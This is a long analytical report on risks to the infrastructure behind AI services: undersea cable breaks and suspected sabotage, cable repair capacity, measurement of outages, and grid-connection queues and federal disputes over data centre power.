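In February 2024 the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, hit a British-owned cargo ship with a missile. The ship damaged three cables as it sank: AAE-1, Europe India Gateway and SEACOM. (*Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* (2026) counts at least four, possibly because two operators' systems share one of the cables.) Repairs took about six months. Scientific American reports that much of that time was spent waiting while companies and governments worked out whether a repair ship could enter the area safely and lawfully.

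This event is hard to classify by cause. An anchor cut the cables, but the Houthis had fired on the ship, so an engineer could record an anchor fault and a military analyst could call it an act of war. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* lists it as an alleged Houthi attack on cables, though nothing suggests that the missile was aimed at anything but the ship.

In September 2025 cables broke again, near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* reports two breaks, while other counts give four, three of which took about five months to repair. The paper notes that the location raised suspicions but cites experts who thought the breaks were probably accidental. In both clusters of breaks, repairs took far longer than the few days a ship needs on site.

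### Taiwan

Both cables connecting the Matsu islands to Taiwan's main island failed in February 2023. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) reports that residents struggled to book medical appointments and businesses lost online orders. Recorded Future estimates that a backup microwave link restored about 5 percent of the lost bandwidth, and the islands did not regain full internet access until April. Taiwanese authorities linked the breaks to Chinese vessels, but no public evidence established that Beijing had ordered them.

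In February 2025 the Hong Tai 58, a ship with a Chinese captain, cut the TPKM3 cable between Taiwan and the Penghu islands. The ship was inside Taiwan's territorial sea, where Taiwanese law applies, and the authorities arrested the captain. A court in Tainan sentenced him to three years in prison that June for intentionally damaging the cable.

Prosecutors also investigated the captain of another vessel, the Hai Hong Gong 66, and decided in 2026 not to charge him. Tong, summarizing the Taiwanese record, attributes such decisions to insufficient evidence.

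The breaks above mostly affected domestic links, which have little to do with AI. The international cables matter more, since Taiwan's chip industry depends on exchanging data with customers and suppliers abroad. Tong co-wrote a 2026 report for a US congressional commission that rates some trans-Pacific routes, including those linking Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines to the United States, as more exposed than others. In its scenarios, several cables fail together, which uses up spare capacity and pushes traffic onto longer routes. How much this would disrupt a chip factory depends on the factory's backup arrangements.

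### Why it is hard to assign blame

A dragged anchor does the same damage to a cable whether it fell by accident or someone dropped it on purpose. To find out which happened, investigators look for evidence on board, such as the condition of the anchor brake, the engine records and the messages between the officers. They can collect this evidence only if they reach the ship before it leaves the region and have legal authority over it.

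Authority depends on where the ship is. A coastal state can enforce its own laws up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from shore. In its exclusive economic zone, which extends from there to 200 nautical miles, it may repair cables but has much weaker powers over foreign crews. The Law of the Sea convention largely leaves crew discipline there to the state whose flag the ship flies. Many owners use a flag of convenience, registering their ships in countries with which they have no other connection, and such a country may have no interest in a distant broken cable.

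| Ship | Flag | Where the damage happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Peng 3 | China | International waters | China led the investigation; Chinese officials sat in on the crew's interviews |
| Eagle S | Cook Islands | Finland's exclusive economic zone | Dismissed in 2025, revived in 2026 |
| Fitburg | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Outside Finland's territorial waters | Two men jailed in 2026; the captain will appeal |
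| Hong Tai 58 | Togo | Taiwan's territorial sea | Captain jailed for three years in 2025 |

The Eagle S flew the Cook Islands flag, an Indian company managed it, and its three senior officers were from Georgia and India. After the first judgment, Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, complained that ships could now break cables freely "as long as you have a flag state that doesn't care".

The appeal ruling only partly closes this gap. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, the Court of Appeal reasoned that an offence can take place both on board the ship and in the country it affects, so the law of either the flag state or the affected country may apply. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the dispute centred on Article 97 of the convention, which gives the flag state and the crew's home countries sole power to prosecute over an "incident of navigation".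 A deliberate act is not an incident of navigation. The Fitburg judges relied on the same distinction when they ruled that they could hear the case.

As a result, a Finnish court has to form a view on intent before it can be sure it has jurisdiction, even though intent is the main thing a trial is supposed to establish. Prosecutors with strong evidence of intent can establish jurisdiction, but those with evidence only of negligence may have to hand the case to the flag state. The rule also gives a captain who has dropped an anchor by accident a good reason to stop and report it, because the protection seems to end when the crew lies about it and sails on.

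These rulings are recent. According to Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, told the Finnish news agency STT that cable damage cases have rarely reached national courts. He expects even experts in international law to find the question very interesting and very difficult.

### Sabotage or accident

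The case for sabotage starts with the Fitburg, because a court heard the evidence and found that the crew knew what it was doing. The Hong Tai 58 verdict was similar. The behavior of some other ships is also hard to explain innocently. Dragging an anchor slows a ship noticeably, yet the Yi Peng 3 went on for a day and a half. Of the nine incidents that Recorded Future counted in the Baltic and around Taiwan in 2024 and early 2025, four involved ships linked to Russia or China that had opaque ownership or moved suspiciously near the cables. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025, "We don't just believe in random things suddenly happening quite often." A state that wanted to damage cables and avoid retaliation would choose a method that looks like an accident, so a lack of proof is partly what we would expect if the damage were sabotage.

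Windward tracks "drifting", in which ships sail slowly over or near cables and pipelines. MarineLink reports that drifting rose 52 percent in the North Sea in 2025, to 13,079 vessels, and 88 percent in the South China Sea region, to 18,401. Security experts see drifting as a way to map this infrastructure in preparation for sabotage. But with so many ships involved, most presumably had ordinary reasons to go slowly, and drifting fell by 5 percent in the Baltic, where the cables were breaking.

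Besides the global base rate, conditions in the Baltic support the accident theory. The sea is on average only 55 metres deep and is full of ships and cables. It also carries much of Russia's "shadow fleet", a group of up to 1,000 ageing tankers and other vessels with obscure owners that move sanctioned Russian goods. More badly maintained ships in a shallow sea will accidentally drop more anchors. The Eagle S fits this explanation well. Prosecutors described a worn brake, a loose chain stopper held down with an inadequate turnbuckle, a corroded pin, and a rusted steel cable attached to the wrong part of the machinery, defects that a deliberate anchor drop would hardly require.

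Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told Martin's news service that their governments were increasingly confident that the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. These governments have good reason to suspect Russia and have access to intelligence that the public lacks. The damage also had little effect, because networks in the region had enough spare capacity to carry the traffic. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* argues that dense, shared networks discourage sabotage in peacetime, because a cut hurts many third parties and sometimes the saboteur too. It finds little legally verified sabotage of communication cables.

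The officials made their assessment before the Fitburg verdict, which is now the strongest evidence against the accident theory. Even so, a deliberate act need not have been directed by a state. A crew might know that its anchor is dragging and carry on because stopping would delay the ship or bring trouble from the owner. That would be a crime, but a much smaller problem than a Russian campaign. This explanation fits the Fitburg less well than the Eagle S, because the Fitburg's lock worked and its anchor had been up the day before. The Baltic record most plausibly includes several accidents made worse by negligence and at least one deliberate act. There is no public proof that a government ordered any of it.

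### The exercise near Svalbard

The evidence that states are preparing to attack cables is stronger than the evidence that they have done so. In April 2026 Britain and Norway announced that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in Arctic waters. In September two anonymous Western officials told Reuters more, in a report carried by MarineLink. They said that GUGI, the Russian defence ministry's deep-sea directorate, had used submersibles near the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard to simulate deploying a new weapon, designed to disable cables without leaving evidence of who did it. British, Norwegian and American forces tracked and confronted the Russian vessels, which left without finishing the exercise.

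Russia damaged no cables. The officials said the exercise rehearsed what Russia might do in a conflict with NATO. British and Norwegian officials then took their findings to Moscow, hoping that Russia would be less likely to use a weapon that others knew about. The officials declined to explain how the weapon works.

Two fibre-optic cables run from Svalbard to mainland Norway at depths of up to 2,700 metres, carrying data from a satellite ground station that NASA and others use. No ship's anchor reaches that deep, so an attacker could not pass off a break there as an anchor accident, the usual innocent explanation. A weapon that left no trace would therefore be much more useful there.

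The details warrant some caution because they come from two anonymous officials on one side, and nobody outside the governments concerned can check whether the weapon does what they say. Russia's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters, and the Kremlin consistently denies sabotage in NATO countries. But Norway's defence minister, Tore Sandvik, confirmed the joint operation on the record, and Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on GUGI.

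The exercise also complicates plans to avoid the Red Sea. Nordic research networks want to build Polar Connect, a 10,000-kilometre cable from Sweden across the Arctic Ocean to Japan and North America. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) points out that the cable's planned route runs close to Svalbard. Adding a route helps even if the new one has dangers of its own, because an attack or accident would have to affect both to cut the connection. It helps less if the same adversary can reach both.

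### How cables get repaired

The repair itself is fairly simple. A ship sails to the fault, and its crew finds and raises the damaged cable with the help of a remotely operated vehicle. The crew splices in a new section, tests the line and lowers it back to the seabed. The ship may have to hold its position for days. Recorded Future cites ICPC figures of $1 million to $3 million for an average repair, and gives 40 days as the median time to restore a cable.

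At 175 faults a year and a median repair time of 40 days, about 19 cables are out of service on an average day. This is a rough estimate, and the true number is probably higher because the median doesn't reflect the length of the few repairs that take months. The internet still works, which indicates that the main routes have a lot of spare capacity.

Much of the 40 days is spent waiting for a ship and for permission. A repair ship needs the coastal state's consent to work in its territorial waters. Sheryl Ong of Global Marine, a British company with its own cable ships, told Scientific American that getting consent can take a month or more. A government can therefore lengthen an outage by being slow to give consent.

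Estimates of the number of cable ships differ because they cover different kinds of ship. Scientific American's figure of fewer than 20 covers ships that only do repairs, out of around 60 that lay or maintain cables. Nikolich and Gallo count about 22 ships equipped for repair, probably including a few that also do other work. Recorded Future's total of about 80 includes every vessel that maintains or extends the network. Some of the laying ships could help in an emergency, but most are busy on long contracts and would be expensive to divert.

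Cable repairs are spread unevenly among ships. An equal split of the world's repairs among 20 ships would give each about nine a year, which is manageable. But the industry consultant Mike Constable told Scientific American that a couple of ships in the Pacific do just two repairs a year, while crews in Southeast Asia, particularly in the South China Sea, are much busier. Repair ships work in regional zones, so an idle ship in one ocean may be weeks away from cables awaiting repair in another.

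The fleet is also getting old. According to a TeleGeography study that Constable co-wrote, nearly two thirds of the maintenance ships will be close to the end of their service life by 2040. Many recent additions are second-hand, including construction ships from the oil and gas industry. Companies spend $4 billion to $5 billion a year on cables, almost double what they spent a decade ago, and plan more than a million kilometres of new ones. Constable says that almost none of that money goes to maintenance ships. The reason is that each cable owner benefits from a larger fleet only when something breaks, and would rather the others paid for it.

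Several breaks at once can overwhelm the repair system. In February 2023 five of Vietnam's international cables suffered damage within a short time, and full restoration took nine months. A volcanic eruption cut off Tonga for five weeks in 2022, and its network was not fully repaired for almost 18 months. Nikolich and Gallo worry that an adversary could cause faults in several places faster than ships can fix them. They say the United States has no plan for this and has had no government-operated repair ship since the Navy deactivated the Zeus in 2025. They want Congress to pay for a larger Cable Security Fleet, an existing federal programme, and to give one federal body the power to decide which cables to repair first.

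Cable owners in the Pacific rely on the Yokohama Zone maintenance agreement, under which three operators provide repair ships. One is S.B. Submarine Systems, a Shanghai company majority-owned by China Communications Services, which the state-owned China Telecommunications Corporation controls. S.B. Submarine Systems has repaired cables that belong to Google and Meta, and American officials have raised concerns about relying on Chinese ships. Nikolich and Gallo note that Beijing could refuse to send them in a conflict over Taiwan.

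Beijing's influence over a repair company is the nearest thing in the repair system to leverage over AI companies. Cutting a cable harms everyone who uses it, but a repair company can choose whose cable to mend, so Beijing could in principle make Google wait. Two other operators in the zone could take over the job, which limits the threat, but a refusal would still lengthen the queue, probably when it was already long. American companies can also reduce the risk in advance by paying for other ships, so China would weaken its leverage by using it or even hinting that it might.

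### What fault records can and cannot show

Fault records are good evidence about ordinary risk. They show that breaks are common, that most happen in shallow, crowded water, and that delays in getting ships and permits often matter more than the damage itself. Operators can use them with some confidence when deciding how many routes to buy.

They also allow a rough check on the 1 percent figure. Cable breaks in 2025 led to two convictions for intentional damage, one for a cable damaged by the Hong Tai 58 and one for two cables damaged by the Fitburg. Three cables out of 150 to 200 faults is 1.5 to 2 percent. The true share could be higher because some cases never reach a court, but it could also be lower because the Fitburg's captain is appealing. Even if it were five times higher, accidents would still cause most faults.

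The check is much less useful for predicting future damage. Peacetime records cover damage by fishermen, captains and the occasional criminal, and a state at war would not behave like any of them. Even if a route has been trouble-free for two decades, a navy may have practised cutting its cable. The Svalbard exercise, for example, does not appear in the fault statistics because nothing broke.

A count of faults also gives every cable the same weight. The Matsu islands lost most of their connection when two cables failed, while the loss of two Baltic cables in November 2024 made almost no observable difference to the countries they served. The effect on an AI company depends on how much of its traffic used the broken cable and how well the remaining routes handled that traffic, and damage records include neither.

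## Traffic measurements and simulated cable cuts

Cable owners know how full their cables are, but most treat the figures as commercial secrets. Outsiders who want to know how a fault affected users have to measure internet traffic themselves or simulate the fault.

### Watching an outage from outside

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers continually exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. Public archives record these lists. If a country's only cable breaks, its addresses disappear from the lists within minutes, so this routing data is good for detecting a complete loss of service. It is poor for detecting congestion, because an address stays listed even when the connection to it is too overloaded to use. It is also of little use for monitoring individual cables, since two networks connected by three cables may exchange the same lists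 after losing one.

A delay probe times how long a small packet takes to reach a distant machine and come back. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, publishes a Cloud Latency Map of the delays between the data centre regions of large cloud providers. The pattern of a delay can suggest its cause. If a round trip suddenly takes 80 milliseconds longer and stays that way, the traffic has probably moved to a route about 8,000 kilometres longer in each direction. A delay that grows every evening and shrinks overnight is more likely to come from congestion. But probes are tiny, so they can arrive quickly even when a large file would transfer slowly, and they don't show how many people a fault affected.

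Traffic counts come closer to measuring the effect on users. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, publishes changes in the traffic it handles from each country. A sharp fall usually means users have lost service, although a power cut or a public holiday can cause a similar fall. Slower connections may barely change the counts, because people still load the same pages but wait longer.

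All of these methods work badly on private networks. When Google copies data between two of its own data centres over a cable it partly owns, the transfer doesn't appear in the public routing archives and no outside company counts it. Delay probes provide some information, since anyone can rent a machine in each of two cloud regions and time the trip between them. But the cloud company chooses the path those packets take and may send its own bulk transfers another way, so outsiders depend on what the company discloses about those transfers.

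### The Red Sea faults of September 2025

Cable breaks near Jeddah, the best-observed recent case, damaged the SEA-ME-WE-4, IMEWE, FALCON and Europe India Gateway systems. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes reported that the disruption began at 5:45 am UTC on Saturday 6 September and affected Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Microsoft warned customers that traffic through the Middle East might take longer, but said that other traffic "is not impacted" (Fortune, 2025). According to its advisory, quoted by Converge Digest, Microsoft had moved traffic between Asia and Europe onto other paths and was rebalancing it every day. It was also discussing extra capacity with other providers in the region, which suggests that its own spare capacity was somewhat limited.

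NetBlocks, which tracks internet access around the world, reported degraded connections in several countries, including India and Pakistan. TechCentral, citing Reuters, reported that the Etisalat and Du networks in the United Arab Emirates were also affected. Kentik's *Telemetry Now Teaser* (2025) describes how Doug Madory, the company's director of internet analysis, used the Cloud Latency Map to find rerouted traffic and jumps in delay.

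Even with all this monitoring, it took days to establish which cables had broken. AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access* reports that authorities in several countries had identified three systems over the weekend and that the list grew to four on the following Tuesday. Outside measurements quickly reveal a problem on a route, but many routes share the same stretch of water, which makes it harder to identify the broken cable.

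Most affected users still had service, but it was slower. Gulf News (2025) reports that internet providers sent traffic along longer paths, which delayed cloud services, streaming and ordinary browsing. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, also reports slowdowns in parts of Asia and the Middle East.

Slow service is sometimes little better than no service. During the 2023 Matsu outage, the microwave link kept the islands online, so routing data would have shown them as connected, but service was so poor that some residents bought Chinese SIM cards to get a usable signal near the coast. Tong argues that emergency planners should test whether backups can support the services people need, because a signal alone is a weak definition of continuity.

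### The effect on AI services

Microsoft and the monitoring firms described networks and cloud services in general. The most direct evidence would be chatbot response times before and after the Red Sea faults, but they did not measure these, so the likely effect has to be calculated.

The sea voyage from London to Mumbai is about 8,000 kilometres longer around Africa than through Suez. A cable on a similar detour would add 40 milliseconds each way, or 80 for a round trip. Opening a new secure connection and sending a question usually takes about three round trips, so the first word of the answer would arrive about a quarter of a second late. The rest would follow at normal speed, because the server doesn't wait for a reply before sending each word. Few users would notice the delay in an answer that takes ten seconds to write.

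Some uses are more sensitive to delay. A quarter-second delay is awkward in a spoken conversation. An AI agent that calls a distant model 100 times in a row, waiting for each answer, would lose about eight seconds over a connection that is already open, which is still minor for a task lasting several minutes or more.

Congestion does more harm than distance. An overloaded router discards packets, which the sender then has to resend, so a chatbot's answer could stall mid-sentence. Text needs very little bandwidth, as estimated earlier, but routers normally don't prioritise it over other traffic such as video. A congested link would therefore disrupt AI text too, though text would remain usable long after video had failed.

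A company can avoid the detour if it has a copy of the model and enough spare chips on the user's side of the break. For example, it could answer a user in Mumbai from a data centre in India or Singapore. So the effect of a cable fault on an AI service depends partly on where the company has put its chips, which cable measurements don't cover.

### AI's share of traffic and who owns the capacity

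Technology companies use most of the international network. In 2024, CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own or lease about half of undersea bandwidth. TeleGeography's 2024 figure for content and cloud networks, a broader group, is almost three quarters, but it measures demand rather than bandwidth owned or leased.

Neither is an estimate of AI's share. Anniki Mikelsaar of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fox News that growing use of AI means "rising capacity requirements on submarine cables", but did not give a number. Outsiders would struggle to produce a reliable figure because the companies encrypt their traffic, and AI answers leave the same data centres as e-mail, files and web pages.

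A rough upper limit for text traffic assumes 100 campuses worldwide like the 1-gigawatt example, each sending 1.6 terabits of text per second across an ocean. The total of 160 terabits per second would fit on the MAREA cable, which can carry 200. Technology companies have stakes in more than 60 cables, so text probably uses at most a few percent of those cables' combined capacity, and likely much less.

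Video and bulk copying between continents could generate much more traffic than AI. Much of the demand that TeleGeography attributes to content and cloud providers comes from transfers within a single company, and only that company can tell how many of them involve AI. AI may be filling up the world's cables, but showing this would require figures that the owners have not published.

Ownership also affects who suffers when capacity runs short. A company that controls its own fibres can postpone bulk copying to make room for customers' queries, and one that owns parts of several cables can move traffic between them without asking anyone. An internet provider that rents capacity on one or two cables has fewer options and may have to buy more when others are also trying to buy it. After a serious fault, the largest AI companies would probably be among the last to lose service, and their purchases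 of extra capacity could worsen the shortage for smaller networks.

### Simulating cuts across the Pacific

The study of trans-Pacific cables that Tong co-wrote simulates faults, whereas the measurements so far come from real ones. The China Strategic Risks Institute produced the study in September 2026 for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The researchers were interested in grey-zone threats, which are hostile acts that stop short of war.

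The first part of the study is a risk model. CircleID's *Google and Meta Undersea Cables Rank Among Pacific's Most Vulnerable to Sabotage* lists the factors in the model's index, including water depth, shipping traffic, ownership, distance from China's maritime claims, and links to Taiwan. Shallow water and heavy traffic make any damage more likely, including accidental damage. The other factors presumably relate more to whether Beijing would want to interfere with a cable.

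An index like this ranks cables by exposure but does not estimate how likely any of them is to break. The ranking also depends on how the researchers weighted each factor, which is a matter of judgement. Several of the systems near the top are still under development, so they have no fault records to check their scores against.

The second part simulates the loss of one cable or several at once and works out where the traffic would go. 陳 (2026) reported in *美報告：組盟國海纜維修隊 納台灣船* that cutting just one cable could overload the direct route from the United States to Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines and force traffic to detour.

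This seems to conflict with the usual experience that networks absorb a single fault, but a simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the cables on a route have equal capacity and are equally full, and their owners share spare capacity. If some cables break, the rest can carry all the traffic only if the route was not too full beforehand. The table gives the highest share of the route's capacity that could have been in use.

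| Cables on the route | One cut | Two cuts | Four cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Route lost | Route lost |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | Route lost |
| 8 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 15 | 93% | 87% | 73% |

AP reports that 15 cables pass through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. If all 15 had equal capacity, the route could lose four and still carry its traffic as long as it was less than 73 percent full. The four cables that broke in 2025 were all more than a decade old, and newer cables usually carry more, so the loss was probably less than four fifteenths of the capacity. On a direct route with only two or three cables, one cut can overload the rest even when the wider network has enough capacity.

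Overloading a direct route also doesn't necessarily cut off service. Traffic between Taiwan and the United States, for instance, could go through Japan or Singapore. Users would see a slowdown like the Red Sea one unless the detours filled up too.

To simulate cable cuts, a modeller has to estimate how much traffic each cable carries, which the owners rarely disclose, and decide whether competing companies would share spare capacity in an emergency. A model that assumes perfect sharing will underestimate shortages. Owners can also raise a cable's capacity by adding equipment at its ends if they have left some of its fibres unused, so a model that leaves out these upgrades will overestimate shortages.

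### One fault at a time, or several

In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), TeleGeography argued that the strategies companies developed against routine accidents will also protect the network against malicious attacks. It cited billions of dollars of investment in new cables on geographically separate routes. The argument is reasonable because rerouting works the same way whatever broke the cable. Its main weakness is that an attacker could damage several cables together, whereas accidents tend to happen separately.

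Accidents sometimes overlap, and slow repairs make this much more likely. By the earlier estimate, about 19 of the world's roughly 600 cables are out of service on an average day, so the average cable is out about 3 percent of the time. On a route with six cables, at least two would be down together for about five days a year.

Repairs near Taiwan can take much longer than that. One segment of the EAC1 cable failed on 26 August 2026, and 陳's report gives the scheduled repair dates as 10 November to 20 December, almost four months from fault to completion. If every repair on the six-cable route took that long, two or more cables would be down at the same time for about a month each year, even without an attack.

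Faster repairs would therefore reduce the danger from accidents and attacks. In its annual report on 18 November, the commission recommended a Pacific fleet of repair ships from the United States and, where necessary, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Congress would have to pass a law to create the fleet.

The one-month estimate assumes that faults are independent, but an earthquake or a deliberate attack by a state could break several cables at once. There is some evidence of Chinese interest in cable routes. CircleID reports that CSIS tracked more than 200 research vessels from 2020 to 2025 and found that Chinese ones spent an unusually large share of their time near subsea infrastructure on the high seas. In September 2026, according to 陳, the Philippine coast guard found a Chinese research ship lingering near a cable route, ignoring radio calls and broadcasting false positions. Surveying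 a cable is very different from cutting it, and these observations can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

The Red Sea measurements are good evidence that a busy route with many cables can lose several and keep working, though more slowly. They are weaker evidence about the Pacific, where some direct routes have fewer cables and an adversary might choose which ones to damage. Simulations can help a company decide how much spare capacity to buy there, as long as it treats them as scenarios rather than forecasts. Satellites would not make up a large shortfall, since cables carry over 99 percent of intercontinental data, according to TeleGeography's testimony.

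## Connection queues and disputes over grid capacity

AI companies more often struggle to get a grid connection than to keep one, and the wait can be longer than the time it takes to build the data centre.

### From application to energisation

Grid companies handle very large customers, called large loads, separately from ordinary customers because connecting one can overload equipment many miles away. Texas sets the threshold at 75 megawatts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has proposed 50 megawatts, according to *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A 1-gigawatt (GW) AI campus is far above both thresholds.

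The developer first applies to the local utility, giving the site, the peak demand and the dates when each stage will need power. Some utilities now ask for much more. NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), a set of presentations to the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, includes one from Xcel Energy, a utility that serves Colorado. Xcel wants computer models of how the site will behave when something goes wrong on the grid, and meters to check the models afterwards. Utilities want this information because data centres have sometimes disconnected from the grid at the same time during a fault.

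Engineers then study the effect of the new load by adding it to a model of the grid and simulating the hours of highest demand, first with everything working and then with each important line or transformer out of service in turn. If another line would overload, or the voltage would drop too far, they add an upgrade to the plan and run the simulation again. They must also check whether the region has enough power plants, because a grid can be short of lines, power plants or both, and the remedies are different.

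The study produces a list of upgrades and their cost. A developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its own site, as Microsoft says it is doing in Wisconsin. The cost of upgrades to the shared network is harder to divide. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines for a 1 GW campus and needs $50 million a year to recover the cost. If the campus opens at 300 megawatts and never grows, its bills might cover $15 million of that, and the utility's other customers would have to pay the remaining $35 million.

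Utilities guard against projects that shrink or fail with transmission security agreements, in which the developer promises a minimum amount of revenue and pays the shortfall or a termination fee if the project falls through or uses less power than planned. Orrick describes one that FERC approved in November 2025 between Amazon and PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, and five more approved in March 2026 between the Chicago-area utility Commonwealth Edison and data centre developers. The developer often has to post security for the expected cost of serving the site for ten years. Judy Chang, a FERC commissioner, warned that a series of privately negotiated deals may not protect other customers well enough, and said the industry needs a standard contract.

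After the developer signs, the utility builds and tests the upgrades, then energises the site, usually in stages as the buildings fill with chips.

### Where the years go

The approval process can be fairly quick. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has a process designed to produce a decision on a large load within 90 days. In Wisconsin, the grid expansion for Microsoft's area needs almost four years, of which approval took only ten months.

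SPP's rules also suggest that it doesn't expect to finish most grid upgrades within two or three years. Since June 2026, a large load there can connect before its upgrades are ready and use the grid on a non-firm basis, meaning SPP can cut its supply when the grid is short of capacity. Orrick reports that this arrangement can last up to seven years.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for equipment. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers waited about 128 weeks, or two and a half years, for a large power transformer. Each one is built to order, and few factories make them. Gas turbines are even scarcer. By late 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the large-turbine market, had committed most of its production through 2028. A developer can shorten the total wait by ordering equipment before the grid connection study is finished, but it risks paying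 for a transformer that the study may show to be the wrong one.

New power plants wait in a separate queue. In June 2026 FERC approved a fast track for plants in PJM, which runs the grid and power market for 67 million people from the mid-Atlantic coast to parts of the Midwest. It takes up to ten projects a year, each of at least 250 megawatts and able to start within three years. A developer must control the whole site and put down $15,000 per megawatt, or $3.75 million for the smallest eligible plant. Ten plants of that size would add 2.5 GW a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers*, PJM's board projects about 70 GW of new large load by 2038, an average of roughly 6 GW a year. Bigger plants would close some of the gap, but the fast track expires at the end of 2027.

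### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. Requests in its large-load queue totalled 438 GW in June 2026, almost 90 percent of that for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The total was about five times the ERCOT grid's record demand of about 85 GW, set in 2023.

Developers will not build most of the nearly 400 GW of data centres they have proposed. At the price of Microsoft's Atlanta campus, building it all would cost well over $10 trillion, more than a third of annual US economic output. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), a Texas Tribune story, reports that ERCOT's forecasts imply that the state must more than quadruple its energy production in six years. It adds that ERCOT itself calls those forecasts wrong because of the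 flood of data centre requests.

ERCOT's February 2026 slides at the NERC conference show that 22.9 GW had got through its formal large-load process. Of this, 14.1 GW had only approved studies, 3.1 GW had permission to switch on but had not done so, and 5.7 GW was operating. Even the operating figure overstates AI load, because it includes cryptocurrency mines and some industrial plants.

| Measure of large-load demand in Texas | GW |
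|---|---|
| All requests in the queue, June 2026 | 438 |
| Through ERCOT's formal process, February 2026 | 22.9 |
| Approved to switch on or already operating | 8.8 |
| Operating | 5.7 |

The operating total was 1.3 percent of the queue. Many of the requests are recent and a real project can take years, so the low share does not mean the rest are fake. The formal process also leaves out sites that connected before it began. Even so, the queue is clearly a poor forecast.

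Connection queues overstate demand for two main reasons. The first is speculation. Applying has traditionally cost little, and an early place in the queue makes land worth much more to a data centre company, so someone with an option on a field and no customer has good reason to apply. The second is duplication. A company that wants one 500-megawatt campus may ask five utilities for power and build wherever it gets the best offer. The five queues then include 2.5 GW of demand, four fifths of which will disappear when the company chooses.

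Phantom requests also slow down real ones. When engineers study requests one at a time, they assume that the projects ahead in the queue will be built. A phantom project can make the next one appear to need a new power line, and if the phantom project withdraws, the engineers may have to redo the study. Each restudy also delays projects further back in the queue.

Texas has tried to fix problems with its connection queue in two ways. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in the state. On 18 June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, approved a process in which ERCOT studies a group of projects together and divides the available capacity among them. The first group is called Batch Zero. Walton (2026) reports in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible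 for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, a Houston utility, expects its load to grow by 50 percent by the end of 2029, mostly because of data centres.

Six weeks later, on 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data centre connections to the ERCOT grid and ordered an audit of every data centre request in the queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid. The audit may be the quickest way to find out which projects are real, but the pause delays serious developers along with speculators.

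*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research company, that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $30 million for every 100 megawatts, compared with the $550 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a one-year delay. Both estimates can be right if BNEF expected a delay of a few months and counted only direct costs, but the gap shows that people use the word "delay" loosely.

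Texas is an extreme case, but other places have the same problem. Xcel told the NERC conference that 13.8 GW of large loads were being studied or waiting to be studied in its Colorado system, where demand peaked at 8.8 GW in 2025. Kevin Conway of the Western Power Pool, speaking for himself, said that small utilities sometimes hear of a proposed data centre second-hand and then find that it would use more electricity than all their existing customers combined.

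Actual demand has grown much more slowly than the queues. According to Dominion Energy's slides, peak demand in its PJM zone rose from 22.2 GW in 2022 to 24.7 GW in 2025. The zone includes northern Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. An increase of 2.5 GW in three years is a lot for one utility to manage, but it is far smaller than the hundreds of gigawatts in the headlines.

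### The federal dispute

In the United States, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while the states regulate retail sales to final customers. A data centre that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, but its power arrives over interstate lines, so both FERC and the state can claim authority over how it connects. Texas mostly avoids this overlap because its grid has few links to the rest of the country.

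On 23 October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, used a rarely invoked power to send FERC a proposal for federal rules on connecting large loads, defined as those above 20 megawatts. His department claimed that these connections fell under FERC's jurisdiction, according to the law firm White & Case. Wright asked FERC to finish by the end of April 2026. The proposal drew over 3,500 pages of comments.

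In December 2025 FERC ruled first on a narrower problem, data centres located beside power plants in PJM. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, unclear rules had led transmission owners to treat developers differently. FERC told PJM to offer several kinds of service, including some for customers who can limit how much they draw from the grid. These customers need fewer upgrades, so they can connect sooner.

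On 18 June 2026 FERC issued orders to all six regional operators under its jurisdiction. Each operator had 60 days either to justify its existing rules or to propose better ones. FERC listed five subjects for them to address:

- faster application and study procedures
- preventing costs from shifting to other customers
- data centres that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of transmission service for flexible large loads
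- power plants built to supply a nearby large load

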